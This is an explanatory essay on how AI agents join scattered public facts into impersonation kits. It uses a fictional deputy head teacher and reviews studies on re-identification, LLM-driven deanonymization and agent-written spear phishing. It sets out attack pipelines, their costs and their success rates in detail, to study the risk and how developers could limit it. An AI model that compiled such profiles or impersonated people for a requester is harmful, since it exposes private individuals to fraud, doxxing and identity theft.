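# AI agents, scattered public facts and impersonation: the harm of aggregation and how developers could limit it

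## What is an impersonation kit, and why does joining public facts matter?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as web search. Given a name, an agent can run searches, open the pages, follow their links and summarize what it finds. People use agents this way to check a builder's references or find a lost cousin. A stranger can also use one to collect whatever is online about someone who never expected anyone to gather it, and then impersonate that person.

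A fragment is a single publicly available item about a person, such as a job title, a voice clip or a relative's name. Aggregation means joining fragments about one person so that together they reveal or enable more than each does alone. An impersonation kit is a collection of fragments that would let someone pass as a particular person to a particular audience.

Almost everything in an impersonation kit may be lawful to read and too dull to hide. Fraud is already a crime, but compiling the kit may do some further harm or create a danger that somebody ought to prevent. If so, that harm or danger must come from joining the facts, because the facts themselves were already public. Researchers came to the subject late. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) listed impersonation among the abuses that agents with web search make possible for people without technical skill, and found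 that work on this kind of aggregation made up only 0.2% of the publications it counted.

### Dana Reyes and her fragments

Dana Reyes is a fictional example of a private person, someone without a public role relevant to the information sought. She is a deputy head teacher in a city of 200,000, runs marathons and has twins. Parents can fairly ask about her qualifications, but her job gives nobody a reason to study her children or her voice. A patient searcher could find six facts about her.

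| Fragment | Publisher | What it reveals alone |
|---|---|---|
| Staff page with name, portrait and work email address | Her school | What any parent at the gate already knows |
| One podcast episode about exam nerves | Her school | How she talks, and what she thinks of revision timetables |
| Marathon results with name, time and age group (40–44) | Race organisers | That she is fit, and her age to within five years |
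| News item on her appointment, naming her old school and university | Local newspaper | An ordinary education |
| Fundraising page that thanks her sister by first name and shows the twins | Dana | That she has a sister and two children |
| Eight years of posts on a public running forum, under a nickname | Dana | The injuries, jokes and bad moods of some runner or other |

Dana published only two of the six facts in the table, so closing her forum account would leave most of them public. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes universities, employers and community groups as "unwitting enablers" of profiling. These organizations publish information for promotion or archiving, see nothing sensitive in any single item, and have little wish to delete it later.

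Joining the rows reveals more about Dana. A forum member once posted a finishing time to the second, and the official results list only one runner with that time, Dana. This links eight years of unguarded posts to her name. In one of them she marks her fortieth birthday with a long run, and the date of the post reveals her date of birth, which no page about her contains. Chen and colleagues sort personal information into three tiers: facts that a page states outright, facts that a reader can infer from a single source, and facts that a reader can learn only by combining several sources. Dana's date of birth is in the third tier.

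Joining the facts also takes them out of the setting in which she shared them. She told other runners about her knee and her birthday, but she didn't tell her bank or the parents at her school. Privacy scholars use the term contextual integrity for the principle that information should travel only in ways that suit the setting it came from. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about personal assistants, which may take what a user shared in one part of life and use it in another.

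### Identifying, profiling, cloning and using

Discussions of AI impersonation often conflate four acts. Identifying someone means working out which named person an account, photograph or record belongs to. Profiling means gathering and joining facts about that person. Cloning means creating an imitation of a specific person's voice, face, writing or answers. Using means presenting the clone, or just the facts, to an audience that then believes it is dealing with that person.

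Each can happen without the others. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, in a passage that Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* quotes, contrasts databases that hold a great deal about a person but rarely connect it to her daily life with a world of checkpoints, where people constantly show who they are and nobody keeps much of a file. Cloning can skip profiling altogether. Prindle Institute's *What Should We Do About AI Identity Theft?* discusses a comedy special in which a voice model, trained on five decades of George Carlin's work, performed new material after his death. Its makers needed recordings, and had no use for his date of birth or his sister's name. (Carlin's estate sued, and they took the special down.)

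An impostor doesn't always need a clone, because many services let a customer reset a password by answering a personal question. *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024) models an attacker whose aims include guessing those answers from public profiles. According to anecdotal reports in the *Position* paper, AI search has already exposed details such as pets' names, which can also serve as security answers.

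Collecting facts about a person, imitating that person and using the imitation to deceive someone are separate acts, and evidence that an agent can do one does not show that it can do the others. An agent that finds a home address in an experiment might still be unable to fool the resident's sister. When researchers supply the recording for a voice clone, their experiment does not test whether a stranger could have found a recording. Collecting and imitating also have different innocent uses. Recruiters profile candidates, and a person who is losing her voice to illness may want a clone of it. Deceit may begin only when somebody uses the result, and the agent that compiled the facts may no longer be involved by then.

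### What the kit contains, and for whom

The simplest facts in a kit, such as an employer, neighbourhood or email address, are used to locate or contact a person. An impostor can use them to reach the institutions and people who deal with Dana. Other facts are used to prove identity, such as a birth date, old schools or a former address. Institutions ask for these because they assume strangers don't know them, so they work like passwords that Dana cannot change.

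An impostor who knows a person's relationships knows whom to approach and what to call them. Current events in the person's life give the impostor a plausible reason to write. If Dana is abroad for a race this weekend, a message about a lost bank card needs little further explanation. Information about current events goes out of date fastest, which is one reason an agent that can search again on Friday is more useful to an impostor than a file bought last year.

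Voice and face samples provide the likeness, and in Dana's case they come from the podcast and the staff portrait. Bukingolts notes in *Mimetic AI Systems* that people now use generative models to imitate the words, voices and bodies of private as well as public figures. Dana's writing is a better source than a recording of her voice for how she opens a message, what she finds funny, and what opinions and memories she has. A clone can draw on those opinions and memories to answer questions the impostor did not prepare for.

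How much of this an impostor needs depends on the audience. *The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2013) similarly defines obscurity as a relation between two parties. A person is obscure to an observer who lacks the information needed to make sense of her, such as her identity, her social connections or the situation. Gossip overheard on a train, for example, is meaningless to a listener who doesn't know whom it concerns. An impostor likewise has to cover only what the audience knows and might check.

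The facts needed to impersonate Dana depend on whom the impersonator wants to deceive. A bank clerk who has never met her works from a short list of questions, so the entire kit may be her birth date, her address and one security answer. A colleague doesn't know her account number, but knows that the Year 9 trip went badly and that Dana signs her emails with a single initial. Her sister knows her childhood nickname and the name of the dog that died, and could catch an impersonator's mistake in one sentence.

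The sister is not necessarily the safest of the three, because she has the strongest reason to act at once if Dana seems to be in trouble. The Prindle Institute essay reports that scammers have called families in a loved one's cloned voice and got them to transfer money. An audience that knows someone well may still not check carefully. So no fixed number of fragments turns a profile into a kit. Three may be enough to fool the clerk, while thousands of forum posts may not get an impostor through a relaxed Sunday call with the sister.

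### Aggregation as a harm of its own

Solove (2004) gives the best-known account of why joining facts can be wrong in itself. In *The Digital Person*, he writes about commercial and government databases and describes an "aggregation effect", in which small pieces of data together form a portrait of a person, as the dots in a Seurat painting form a picture. He uses this idea to argue against the "secrecy paradigm", the assumption that privacy protects only what is hidden. Under that assumption, a file of facts that other people already know would not invade anyone's privacy.

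Gathering facts about a person can reveal new things about her and give access to more of her records. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2006) treats aggregation as a distinct problem because combined data can expose facts that the person did not expect anyone to know when she gave up each piece. Solove also wrote that "information breeds information." His example was the US Social Security number, which discloses almost nothing about its holder but gives access to her financial, educational and medical records.

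For impersonation, the unlocking matters more. A stranger who learned Dana's date of birth could use it to help impersonate her, even though she would not be embarrassed that the stranger knew it.

An impersonation of Dana would involve several of the taxonomy's sixteen entries. Solove lists identification, aggregation, appropriation (using someone's identity to serve another's aims) and distortion (spreading false or misleading information about someone) separately. So a person who compiles a kit and never uses it has still engaged in aggregation, even though a law that covers only the disclosure of secrets would not apply. Solove does not treat any of these acts as inherently bad, and says that privacy has to be balanced against free speech, security and transparency.

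Solove's account needs some adjusting to fit AI agents. The databases of 2004 grew through the work of many businesses and agencies, and he argued that the law missed the harm because each step was "relatively small and innocuous". An AI agent can join the facts in one sitting, at one person's request, which should make responsibility easier to assign. The victim's position also differs. Solove describes a Maryland woman who lost jobs for years because her wrongful arrest for burglary stayed in official databases. The weakness in both cases is that an institution knows the person only as data, but employers believed the file over the woman, while a bank deceived with an impersonation kit believes that whoever holds the file is the victim.

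Not everyone accepts that there can be a privacy interest in a collection of public facts. The Brookings essay *Databuse* argues that people knowingly hand over such data, often in exchange for some benefit, and that it takes "intellectual jujitsu" to turn the collection into an enforceable interest. Legal scholars still disagree about the taxonomy itself, and Solove (2026) replies to a critique by María Angel and Ryan Calo.

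The essay's point about exchange has some force for loyalty cards, but much less for Dana, who made no bargain with the local newspaper. The essay is right that "privacy" is too vague a word to describe the harms people fear, and this suggests a more modest argument, that joining the public facts about Dana lets a stranger do something to her that the separate facts did not. This argument doesn't depend on Dana having a right over the combined facts, and evidence can show whether it is true.

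### Practical obscurity, or protection by cost

The fragments were always public, but strangers seldom joined them, mostly because of the work involved. Practical obscurity is the protection a person has when public facts about them are scattered and hard to gather, and the US Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in it in 1989. IAPP (2013), summarising an essay by Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger, explains that effort deters the "less committed". People rely on this obscurity without thinking about it. *The Great Scrape* (Solove and Hartzog, 2025) gives the example of taking out the rubbish in pyjamas on a public street where the odds of being seen are low.

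Hartzog and Stutzman name four things that make online information easy to discover and understand: search engines can find it, no password blocks it, it identifies the person, and an outsider can follow it. Information that lacks any one of these is obscure to some degree. Dana's forum posts lack her name, and half the jokes make sense only to other regulars. A text search may not find what she says in the podcast. An agent that can match accounts, transcribe audio and read eight years of chatter weakens those protections, though a password still keeps it out.

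Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that investigating the average person was never worth the cost. Their agent answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at one-eighteenth of the cost. When volunteers read the dossiers about themselves, their median guess was that each represented 30 hours of human work. Chen and colleagues report profiles with over 90% factual accuracy, produced within 10 minutes for less than $3.

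The cost of building a profile affects whom an impostor will target. An impostor who cares only about money will try when *p* × *G* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the money a successful attempt brings in and *c* is the cost of trying. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds and brings in $2,000 (both figures are invented), so an average attempt is worth $20. If the profile takes 30 hours of work at $10 an hour, the attempt costs $300 and a rational impostor would leave Dana alone. If the profile costs $3, she becomes worth targeting, and so does every other teacher in the city.

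Practical obscurity protected Dana from people who had no particular reason to target her. It never stopped a determined ex-partner or a hired detective, because such people have a reason to pick her and will pay for the search. How much of that protection is gone depends on *c*, which covers the whole attempt and not just the price of a profile. Somebody, or some system, still has to talk to the bank and move the money. If those steps cost far more than $20, cheap profiling alone will not make Dana a target.

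## How few facts are enough to identify someone?

An impostor who wants to use Dana's running posts first has to learn that she wrote them. Linking a pseudonymous or supposedly anonymous record to a named person is called re-identification. Researchers have measured it for more than 25 years, largely because hospitals, phone companies and websites kept removing names from records and releasing them as anonymous. A few facts are often enough to identify someone, but this depends heavily on which facts they are and who else is in the group being searched.

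### Counting in bits

Information theory measures in bits how much a fact reduces the number of people who fit a description. Each bit halves that number. A fact shared by a fraction *p* of people carries −log₂(*p*) bits, so something true of one person in eight carries three bits. If facts are independent, their bits can be added together. The United States has about 340 million residents, or roughly 2 to the power of 28.3, so 28.3 bits are enough to identify one of them.

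A person's ZIP code, birth date and sex can together supply that much. The United States has about 33,000 five-digit ZIP codes (postcodes), so knowing someone's ZIP code provides at most 15 bits. A 78-year lifespan allows about 28,500 possible birth dates, so a birth date provides at most 14.8 bits, and sex adds at most 1. The total of 30.8 bits is a ceiling because it assumes that every ZIP code has the same population and that every age is equally common. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts the total at 29.7 bits, also with simplifying assumptions.

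The same kind of fact can reveal more about one person than another. In 1990 one ZIP code in Massachusetts had 65,001 residents, so learning that someone lived there provided only 11.9 bits of information. Another, which covered the university at Stony Brook, New York, had 5,418 residents and provided 15.5 bits. More people live in ZIP codes with large populations than in those with small ones, so the typical American's ZIP code reveals less than the ceiling.

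A fact also does less to identify someone when another fact already hints at it. At Stony Brook, 86% of the residents were aged 19 to 24, so the ZIP code alone gave a good idea of someone's age, and the birth date added less than usual. Those 4,666 young people had only 4,380 possible combinations of birth date and sex. If their birthdays fell at random, about a third of them had a combination that no one else in the group shared.

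Suppose the runner on Dana's forum has let slip that she holds a senior post in a school, has twins and ran last year's city marathon. Suppose too that these facts are true of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 80 people in her city of 200,000 (all invented figures). If the facts are independent, the expected number of other people who fit all three is

200,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/80 = 0.025.

There is then a 97.5% chance that Dana is the only match, even though 200 people in the city hold such posts and 2,000 have twins. But if the city's senior teachers train together and a quarter of them ran the marathon, the expected number of other matches rises to 0.5, and the chance that Dana is the only one falls to about 61%.

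### The classic studies

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Medical records circulating at the time included the last three but not names. By matching the two, she found the medical records of William Weld, a governor of the state. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans probably had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date. The share was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

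Sweeney's 87% is probably too high, though writers on privacy still repeat it. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. Her counting rule may account for much of it. She counted all the residents of a ZIP code in a given age band as unique if they did not outnumber the possible combinations of birth date and sex. But people can share a combination even when there are enough for everyone. If 7,300 people are spread at random over 7,300 combinations, only about 37% of them have one to themselves. A commenter on John D. Cook's blog allowed for this sharing in a rough calculation and got about 64%.

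Golle's figures also show that identification depends heavily on the exact day of birth. ZIP code, sex, and month and year of birth uniquely identify only 4.2% of Americans, or 0.2% without the month. So the forum post about Dana's fortieth birthday does far more to identify her than the age group in her marathon results. People who are not unique may still be easy to narrow down, since county, sex and full birth date place 43.6% of the population in a group of five or fewer.

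Behaviour supplies many more facts than demography does. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could link anonymous film ratings, which Netflix had released for a prize contest, to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method gave extra weight to rarely rated films, tolerated small errors in scores and dates, and made a guess only when the best match stood well clear of the next. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, re-ran this attack on pools of 1,000 users. They gave the attacker a few of each target's ratings, after shifting about half of the scores by a star and the dates by up to three weeks. Eight ratings were enough to find the right user more than 98% of the time. Four ratings worked about 91% of the time, and two worked 56% to 60% of the time. (A pool of 1,000 needs only 10 bits, so a national one would demand more.)

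Location data can identify people with similarly few facts. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points in time and space singled out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a mobile phone dataset. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimated that four points would still single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million, in response to other scholars' objection that such results hold only for small datasets. They could prove only that the share was at least 22% with four points and at least 87% with five.

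### Unique is not the same as named

To put a name to a unique record, an attacker needs a second source that lists the target's name alongside matching facts. In 2007 John Krumm took two weeks of GPS traces from 172 drivers, worked out where each driver probably lived and looked up the addresses in a free directory, which let him name about 5% of them.

Sweeney later tried to name volunteers who had put their DNA data online without their names. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and that her team named 241 of those, or 42%. The DNA project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct. The 42% is well below the 63% of people Golle estimated to be unique. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* calls the work important but says it is not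 an indictment of de-identification. The matching depended on public records such as voter lists, and on volunteers having published their full birth dates.

Some statisticians go further and say that even a perfect match proves little. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) illustrates the objection with an insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers. An employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee. The insurer can answer that the record might belong to someone else, since any of the 99,000 customers missing from the file might fit equally well.

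Rocher and colleagues answer by calculating how likely such a match is to be right. They fit a model to a sample to learn how common each attribute is and which attributes go together, then use it to estimate how many people in the whole population share the target's attributes. If the expected number of other people who share them is λ, the chance that the target is unique is close to *e*^−λ, and the chance that the match is correct is close to (1 − *e*^−λ)/λ. The chance of a correct match is higher because an attacker who cannot tell three people apart still picks the right one a third of the time.

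Under the model, Governor Weld had a 58% chance of being unique on those three facts, and Sweeney's match, the most famous re-identification in the field, had a 77% chance of being correct. Adding his number of children, five, would have raised the chance of a correct match to 99.8%. By the same formula, a match to Dana is 98.8% likely to be correct if her three facts are independent, but only 79% likely if teachers run together.

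The model does well on real data. Rocher and colleagues trained it on 1% of a US census file, and when it rated a record as more than 95% likely to be unique, it was wrong about 5% of the time. They also estimate that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. A partial dataset therefore doesn't always leave room to deny that a record belongs to a particular person. Krumm's difficulty remains, because the attacker must still find a source with a name in it.

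### From tables to ordinary writing

All these attacks needed tables, with columns for birth date and ZIP code. For a long time, only a patient human reader could have turned Dana's eight years of forum posts into such a table.

Language models can now do that reading. In *Beyond memorization* (2024), Robin Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from short public texts with up to 85% accuracy. The models were about 240 times faster than human investigators and cost about a hundredth as much. In 2025, Yuntao Du and colleagues reported 85% to 92% accuracy with a team of four AI agents, though the researchers still searched LinkedIn by hand to match the traits to a person. Dana might never write the word "teacher", but if she complains about inspectors and can only travel in August, a model may well guess her job.

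Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the rest in February 2026. They divide the attack into four stages:

- **Extract.** A language model reads someone's posts and lists the facts that could help to identify the writer, whether stated or implied.
- **Search.** Software converts each list into an embedding, a string of numbers in which similar descriptions lie close together, and retrieves the nearest candidates.
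- **Reason.** A model compares the shortlisted people in detail and picks one or none of them.
- **Calibrate.** Each match gets a confidence score, so that the attacker can act on the surest matches and drop the others.

The last stage involves a tradeoff between precision and recall. Precision is the share of an attacker's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of all targets the attacker correctly identifies. An attacker who guesses only when very sure will have high precision but miss many people.

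In the main test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They could check the matches because these people had linked to LinkedIn from their forum biographies, and they removed the links and names before the test. They started with a known name and looked for an unknown nickname, as an impostor who had already chosen Dana would.

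At 99% precision, an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1% of the accounts. The embedding search alone found 4.4%, and adding the reasoning stage raised recall to 45.1%. A separate run in the same paper, on the effect of pool size, gave 33.0% at the same precision, so the exact figure is uncertain. The 0.1% is also a weak baseline, since Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their method for ratings, not biographical details. The results are closer when the data are ratings. When Ko and colleagues gave agents two noisy Netflix ratings, GPT-5 found 79.2% of users, compared with 56% to 60% for the classical method, but Claude 4.5 found only 53.3%.

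Another test by Lermen and colleagues supports the arithmetic of bits. They split the activity of each of 9,781 Reddit users in two, according to which film forum it was posted in, and tried to match the halves using only what the users said about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users whose halves had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

The researchers also tried the simpler approach of giving an AI agent a description of a pseudonymous person and letting it search the web for a name. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost $1 to $4. It did worse with 36 people who had asked for career advice on Reddit, naming 9, probably because their posts were mostly generic talk about software jobs. The researchers then gave it interviews with 33 scientists from a set that the AI company Anthropic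 had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11, and the researchers judged from the public record that 9 of those names were right, though nobody outside Anthropic can check that count for certain.

### Why most people are harder to find

The Hacker News users in these tests had all published a link to their real names. They had little reason to be careful in their posts and probably mentioned their employer and city more freely than someone who is hiding would. Removing the link for the test does not correct for this. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall is probably higher than it would be for the average account. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make riskier guesses about other accounts.

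Even if that is right, precision depends on something the attacker cannot control, which is how often there is a match to find. In the LinkedIn test every target had an account in the pool. Most deputy head teachers have no secret account on any given forum. Lermen and colleagues write precision as

π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool, and TPR is the recall. FMR is the rate of wrong guesses about people who have a match, and FPIR is the rate of guesses about people who have no match, all of which are wrong. Suppose an attack has a recall of 45% and both error rates are 0.5% (invented figures, but close to the best results above).

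| Share of targets with a match | Right names per 10,000 targets | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45 | 50 | 1% |

The attack is equally good in every row. An attacker can respond by raising the confidence threshold. Lermen and colleagues report that this still finds about 9% of the matchable Reddit users at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 has a match. That claim needs caution, because to keep 90% precision under those conditions, the attack must wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the people who have no match. The experiment included only 5,000 such people, too few to distinguish an error rate of one in a million from one in ten thousand.

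Recall falls slowly as the pool of candidates grows. At 90% precision, it fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, and the researchers project about 45% with a million by extrapolating the trend. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) offers a more principled way to make such forecasts, using a two-parameter model to predict from small experiments how accuracy will change in a real population.

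### Later tests in 2026

Several groups have tried to identify people from the Anthropic interviews. Tianshi Li named 6 of 24 scientists in January, and Ko and colleagues also found 6, possibly the same ones. In October, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people who weren't scientists. It accepted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 people, or 3.4%. That figure comes from a small model and a strict rule, so a determined attacker might identify more people. It is still a better guide to the risk for an ordinary professional than the rate of 9 in 33 scientists, because the researchers had picked those 33 for talking about their published work.

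Because nobody could confirm the 43 names, Wen and Li built a test with known answers. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of these people. For six of the stronger set-ups, 89% to 97% of the high-confidence names were right. Averaged over all the set-ups, high-confidence guesses identified 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. A professor's institution, research field and publications are indexed online and together point to one person, whereas an actor shares a film credit with a large cast. Dana, who has a staff page and race results but no publications, would presumably be harder to identify than the professors and easier than the actors.

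The researchers used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. At least one model still solved 85.3% of them, because a role, a project and a span of years can identify someone even without names. With web access switched off, three models named 15% to 28% of the 822 people from what they had learned in training.

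Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, returned to Krumm's problem of putting names to location traces. They simulated three weeks of phone locations around the real homes and workplaces of 43 consenting people in Switzerland, then had AI agents search public sources for the names. The agents named 19 people, 18 of them correctly (42% of the sample), at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes per attempt. The researchers' own checks indicated that only 25 of the 43 could be named from public sources at all. Good Swiss registers helped, and people listed in a public residential register were easier to find. The sample is small, but the rise from Krumm's 5% to 42% suggests that much of the old protection came from the work of looking things up.

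Identifying people from ordinary chat logs has so far proved harder. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with explicit identifiers masked, and it identified one person. Most of the conversations had too few distinctive details to narrow the candidates down further than a broad group.

### Identification and imitation

Each of these experiments ends when the attacker names a person or matches one account to another, and the researchers check whether the answer is right. None of them tested whether the attacker could then impersonate that person, and the facts that identify people are often useless for imitating them. An impostor can't learn how Dana talks from her finishing time, even though it picks her out of thousands of runners. Her school podcast has almost no value for re-identification, since her name is already on it, but it is the best recording of her voice that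 a stranger could find.

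## What have AI agents been shown to collect about people, and to do with it?

An impostor who knows which forum account is Dana's still has to collect the useful facts and turn them into a message or a performance. Researchers have been testing AI agents on both tasks since 2024.

*When LLMs Go Online*, by Kim, Song and colleagues, tested AI models on three tasks: collecting contact details, writing social media posts in a named person's voice, and writing phishing emails, which try to get the recipient to click a malicious link. It compared a model that had only what it learned in training with an agent that could read search results and another that could also open pages and follow links. The paper was presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, but it tested models from July 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its success rates are for agents several generations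 old.

### Staff directories at two cents a head

For the first task, the agent received only the name of a university. It listed the computer science professors there and looked up each one's email address, phone number, office and personal web page. The researchers ran this task for ten leading universities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with page navigation did best, finding 612 professors. The paper's introduction reports "up to 535.6 PII items" (personally identifiable information). This figure is the average across the five types of data, not a count per person. It includes 612 names, about 579 email addresses and 382 phone numbers, and works out to about 4.4 of the five possible items per professor. The model on its own averaged 348.4 items per type, and only 795 of the 1,384 names it gave were right.

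The abstract also reports "precision" of up to 95.9%, which is the share of professors for whom the GPT-4o agent found a correct email address in at least one of five attempts. This figure is closer to recall than to precision, because an impostor who got two different addresses from five attempts wouldn't know which was correct.

Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o took under 10 seconds and cost 2 to 3 cents per task on average when the agent could only search. This agent was the cheapest, but it was worse at finding phone numbers and offices, so it did not give the best results.

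Universities publish staff directories so that people can find these details. An agent that copies Dana's work email address from her school's website saves somebody a minute of searching and combines very little information.

### The 93.9% and the 46.67%

In the second task, agents wrote posts in the names of 50 professors. Some posts recommended doing research on AI, and others made the more doubtful claim that language models are highly secure against misuse. In the third, 60 people gave their work email addresses, and the models wrote phishing emails to them. In pilot tests of the emails, the navigating agent did no better than the searching one, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

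| Result | Bare model | With search | With search and navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts rated authentic, mild claim (GPT-4o) | 75.5% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| Posts rated authentic, mild claim (Claude) | 65.3% | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| Posts rated authentic, doubtful claim (GPT-4o) | 40.8% | 61.2% | 73.5% |
| Posts rated authentic, doubtful claim (Claude) | 6.1% | 40.8% | 69.4% |
| People who said they would click (GPT-4o) | 10% | 20% | – |
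| People who said they would click (Claude) | 21.7% | 26.7% | – |

The 93.9% in the first row, one of the paper's headline results, comes from three language models that decided by majority vote whether the professor had written the post. They could look the professor up online, so a post that named the right university and research field had a good chance of passing. Human reviewers who followed the same instructions agreed with the models more than 90% of the time, but nothing in the paper suggests that they knew the professors. The researchers also had no genuine posts on these subjects for comparison, so nobody knows how often the judges would have accepted one. The 93.9% shows that the posts fitted the professors' public records, which is much easier than convincing a colleague.

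Without web access, GPT-4o scored 75.5% on the same claim, so web access added 18 points. The gain was much larger for a doubtful claim, where Claude's score rose from 6.1% to 69.4%. Biographical detail may matter most when readers have reason to doubt the message itself.

The abstract says that agents boosted the click rate by 46.67%, the other headline figure, while the introduction says that up to 46.67% of participants clicked. The full results support the introduction, except that participants only read the emails in a survey and said what they would do. For one type of email, sent by someone outside the target's own institution, 28 of the 60 participants said they would click the link. The researchers had no bare-model version of that email, so they could not measure a boost. Where they did test matched versions, search raised the number of people who said they would click from 13 to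 16 with Claude and from 6 to 12 with GPT-4o.

### Emails that people really received

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person) on 101 people. The participants, recruited mostly through universities, expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know that the researchers would track their clicks. An agent took each person's affiliation and field of work from the sign-up form, searched the web and wrote a profile. It found correct and sufficient information in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it profiled the wrong person.

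The researchers divided the participants into four groups. An ordinary spam email, reworded until it got past spam filters, drew clicks from 12% of its group. An email written by human experts and fully automated emails based on the agent's profiles each drew 54%, and automated emails that a person had checked drew 56%. The true rates may be higher, because only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity, such as claiming their gift card.

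The automated process cost about four cents per email. The researchers also did the same work by hand for four targets, which took 34 minutes per target, most of it spent gathering information. At the $10 an hour assumed earlier for Dana's impostor, that labour would cost $5.67 per target, about 140 times as much.

### From contact details to life stories

Newer agents gather much more than an address and a research field. Chen and colleagues gave their agent only a person's name and main affiliation. In a test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, it found about 68 facts per person in six minutes. The volunteers checked every item about themselves and confirmed 92% of them. In a separate test on 30 computer scientists, three doctoral students working by hand found about 15 facts per target in 18 minutes, all of them correct.

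How the developer builds the agent matters a great deal. When ordinary AI products with web access collected facts about the same 30 computer scientists, their accuracy ranged from under 1% to 92%. The most accurate product found only about nine facts per person. Chen and colleagues' agent used the same underlying model as that product and found about 70 per person, with the same accuracy.

The agent followed a link from one volunteer's homepage to a social media account about hobbies, where the posts carried dates and locations. It combined cafés near work, weekend posts from another city and restaurant prices to work out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all three inferences, none of which appeared on any single page.

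Casoria and Romano (2026), in *Social-HUMINT*, profiled 14 cybersecurity professionals from their Facebook and LinkedIn accounts. Their system took about eight and a half minutes per person, and 97.9% of the facts it extracted were correct. They then tested whether a profile could predict how to approach someone. Each participant ranked four options on each of 12 questions, and the system picked the person's first choice 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It did best on questions about communication style and worst on interests, probably because people write in a similar style across posts but mention their interests only occasionally. The researchers never contacted anyone under false pretences, so the study measured people's preferences but did not test whether the profiles could be used to deceive them.

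These studies give very different prices, mainly because they bought different things:

- about 2 cents for a professor's contact details
- about 4 cents for a short profile and an email based on it
- 14 to 18 cents for a profile from two social media accounts
- under $3 for a search across the web

These prices, like the $1 to $4 per search that Lermen and colleagues paid, are well below the $20 that an average attempt was worth in the earlier example. But they cover only the fees for using the models, not the work of building the agent.

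Most of the people in these experiments were easy targets, because professors and conference-paper authors have detailed public records. Even Chen and colleagues' more varied sample was about half scholars. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, up to 41% of participants outside universities said that nothing in an email from a searching agent matched them, compared with at most 12% of researchers. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of automated work with public sources, reports that a group of studies on collection had never tested non-English sources.

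On the other hand, even the 2026 studies used models from 2024 and 2025. Current agents would probably do better on the same people.

### Wrong people, old facts and inventions

An agent that searches for a person by name may find someone else with the same name. Heiding and colleagues' agent sometimes profiled the wrong person even though it knew each target's affiliation and field. In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues profiled members of their own team, starting from only a name. They list shared names, out-of-date employers and duplicated publication records among the possible errors in a profile. They added a stage that merges duplicates and resolves contradictions, and they report that it helped but give no error rates.

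Some of the trouble starts in the tools that agents use. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) used a model to read the source code of 418 lookup tools. Many tools limit the number of results they return, and among those from general-purpose collections, about two in five of the tools with such limits gave no sign that more records existed. An agent that receives one record for Dana Reyes may therefore have no reason to suspect there is another. A developer can guard against this by having the tool check whether a name is ambiguous. The tool described in *mimeo* (2026), which compiles the published work of well-known experts, does this first, and if the name is ambiguous, it either asks the user to choose or stops.

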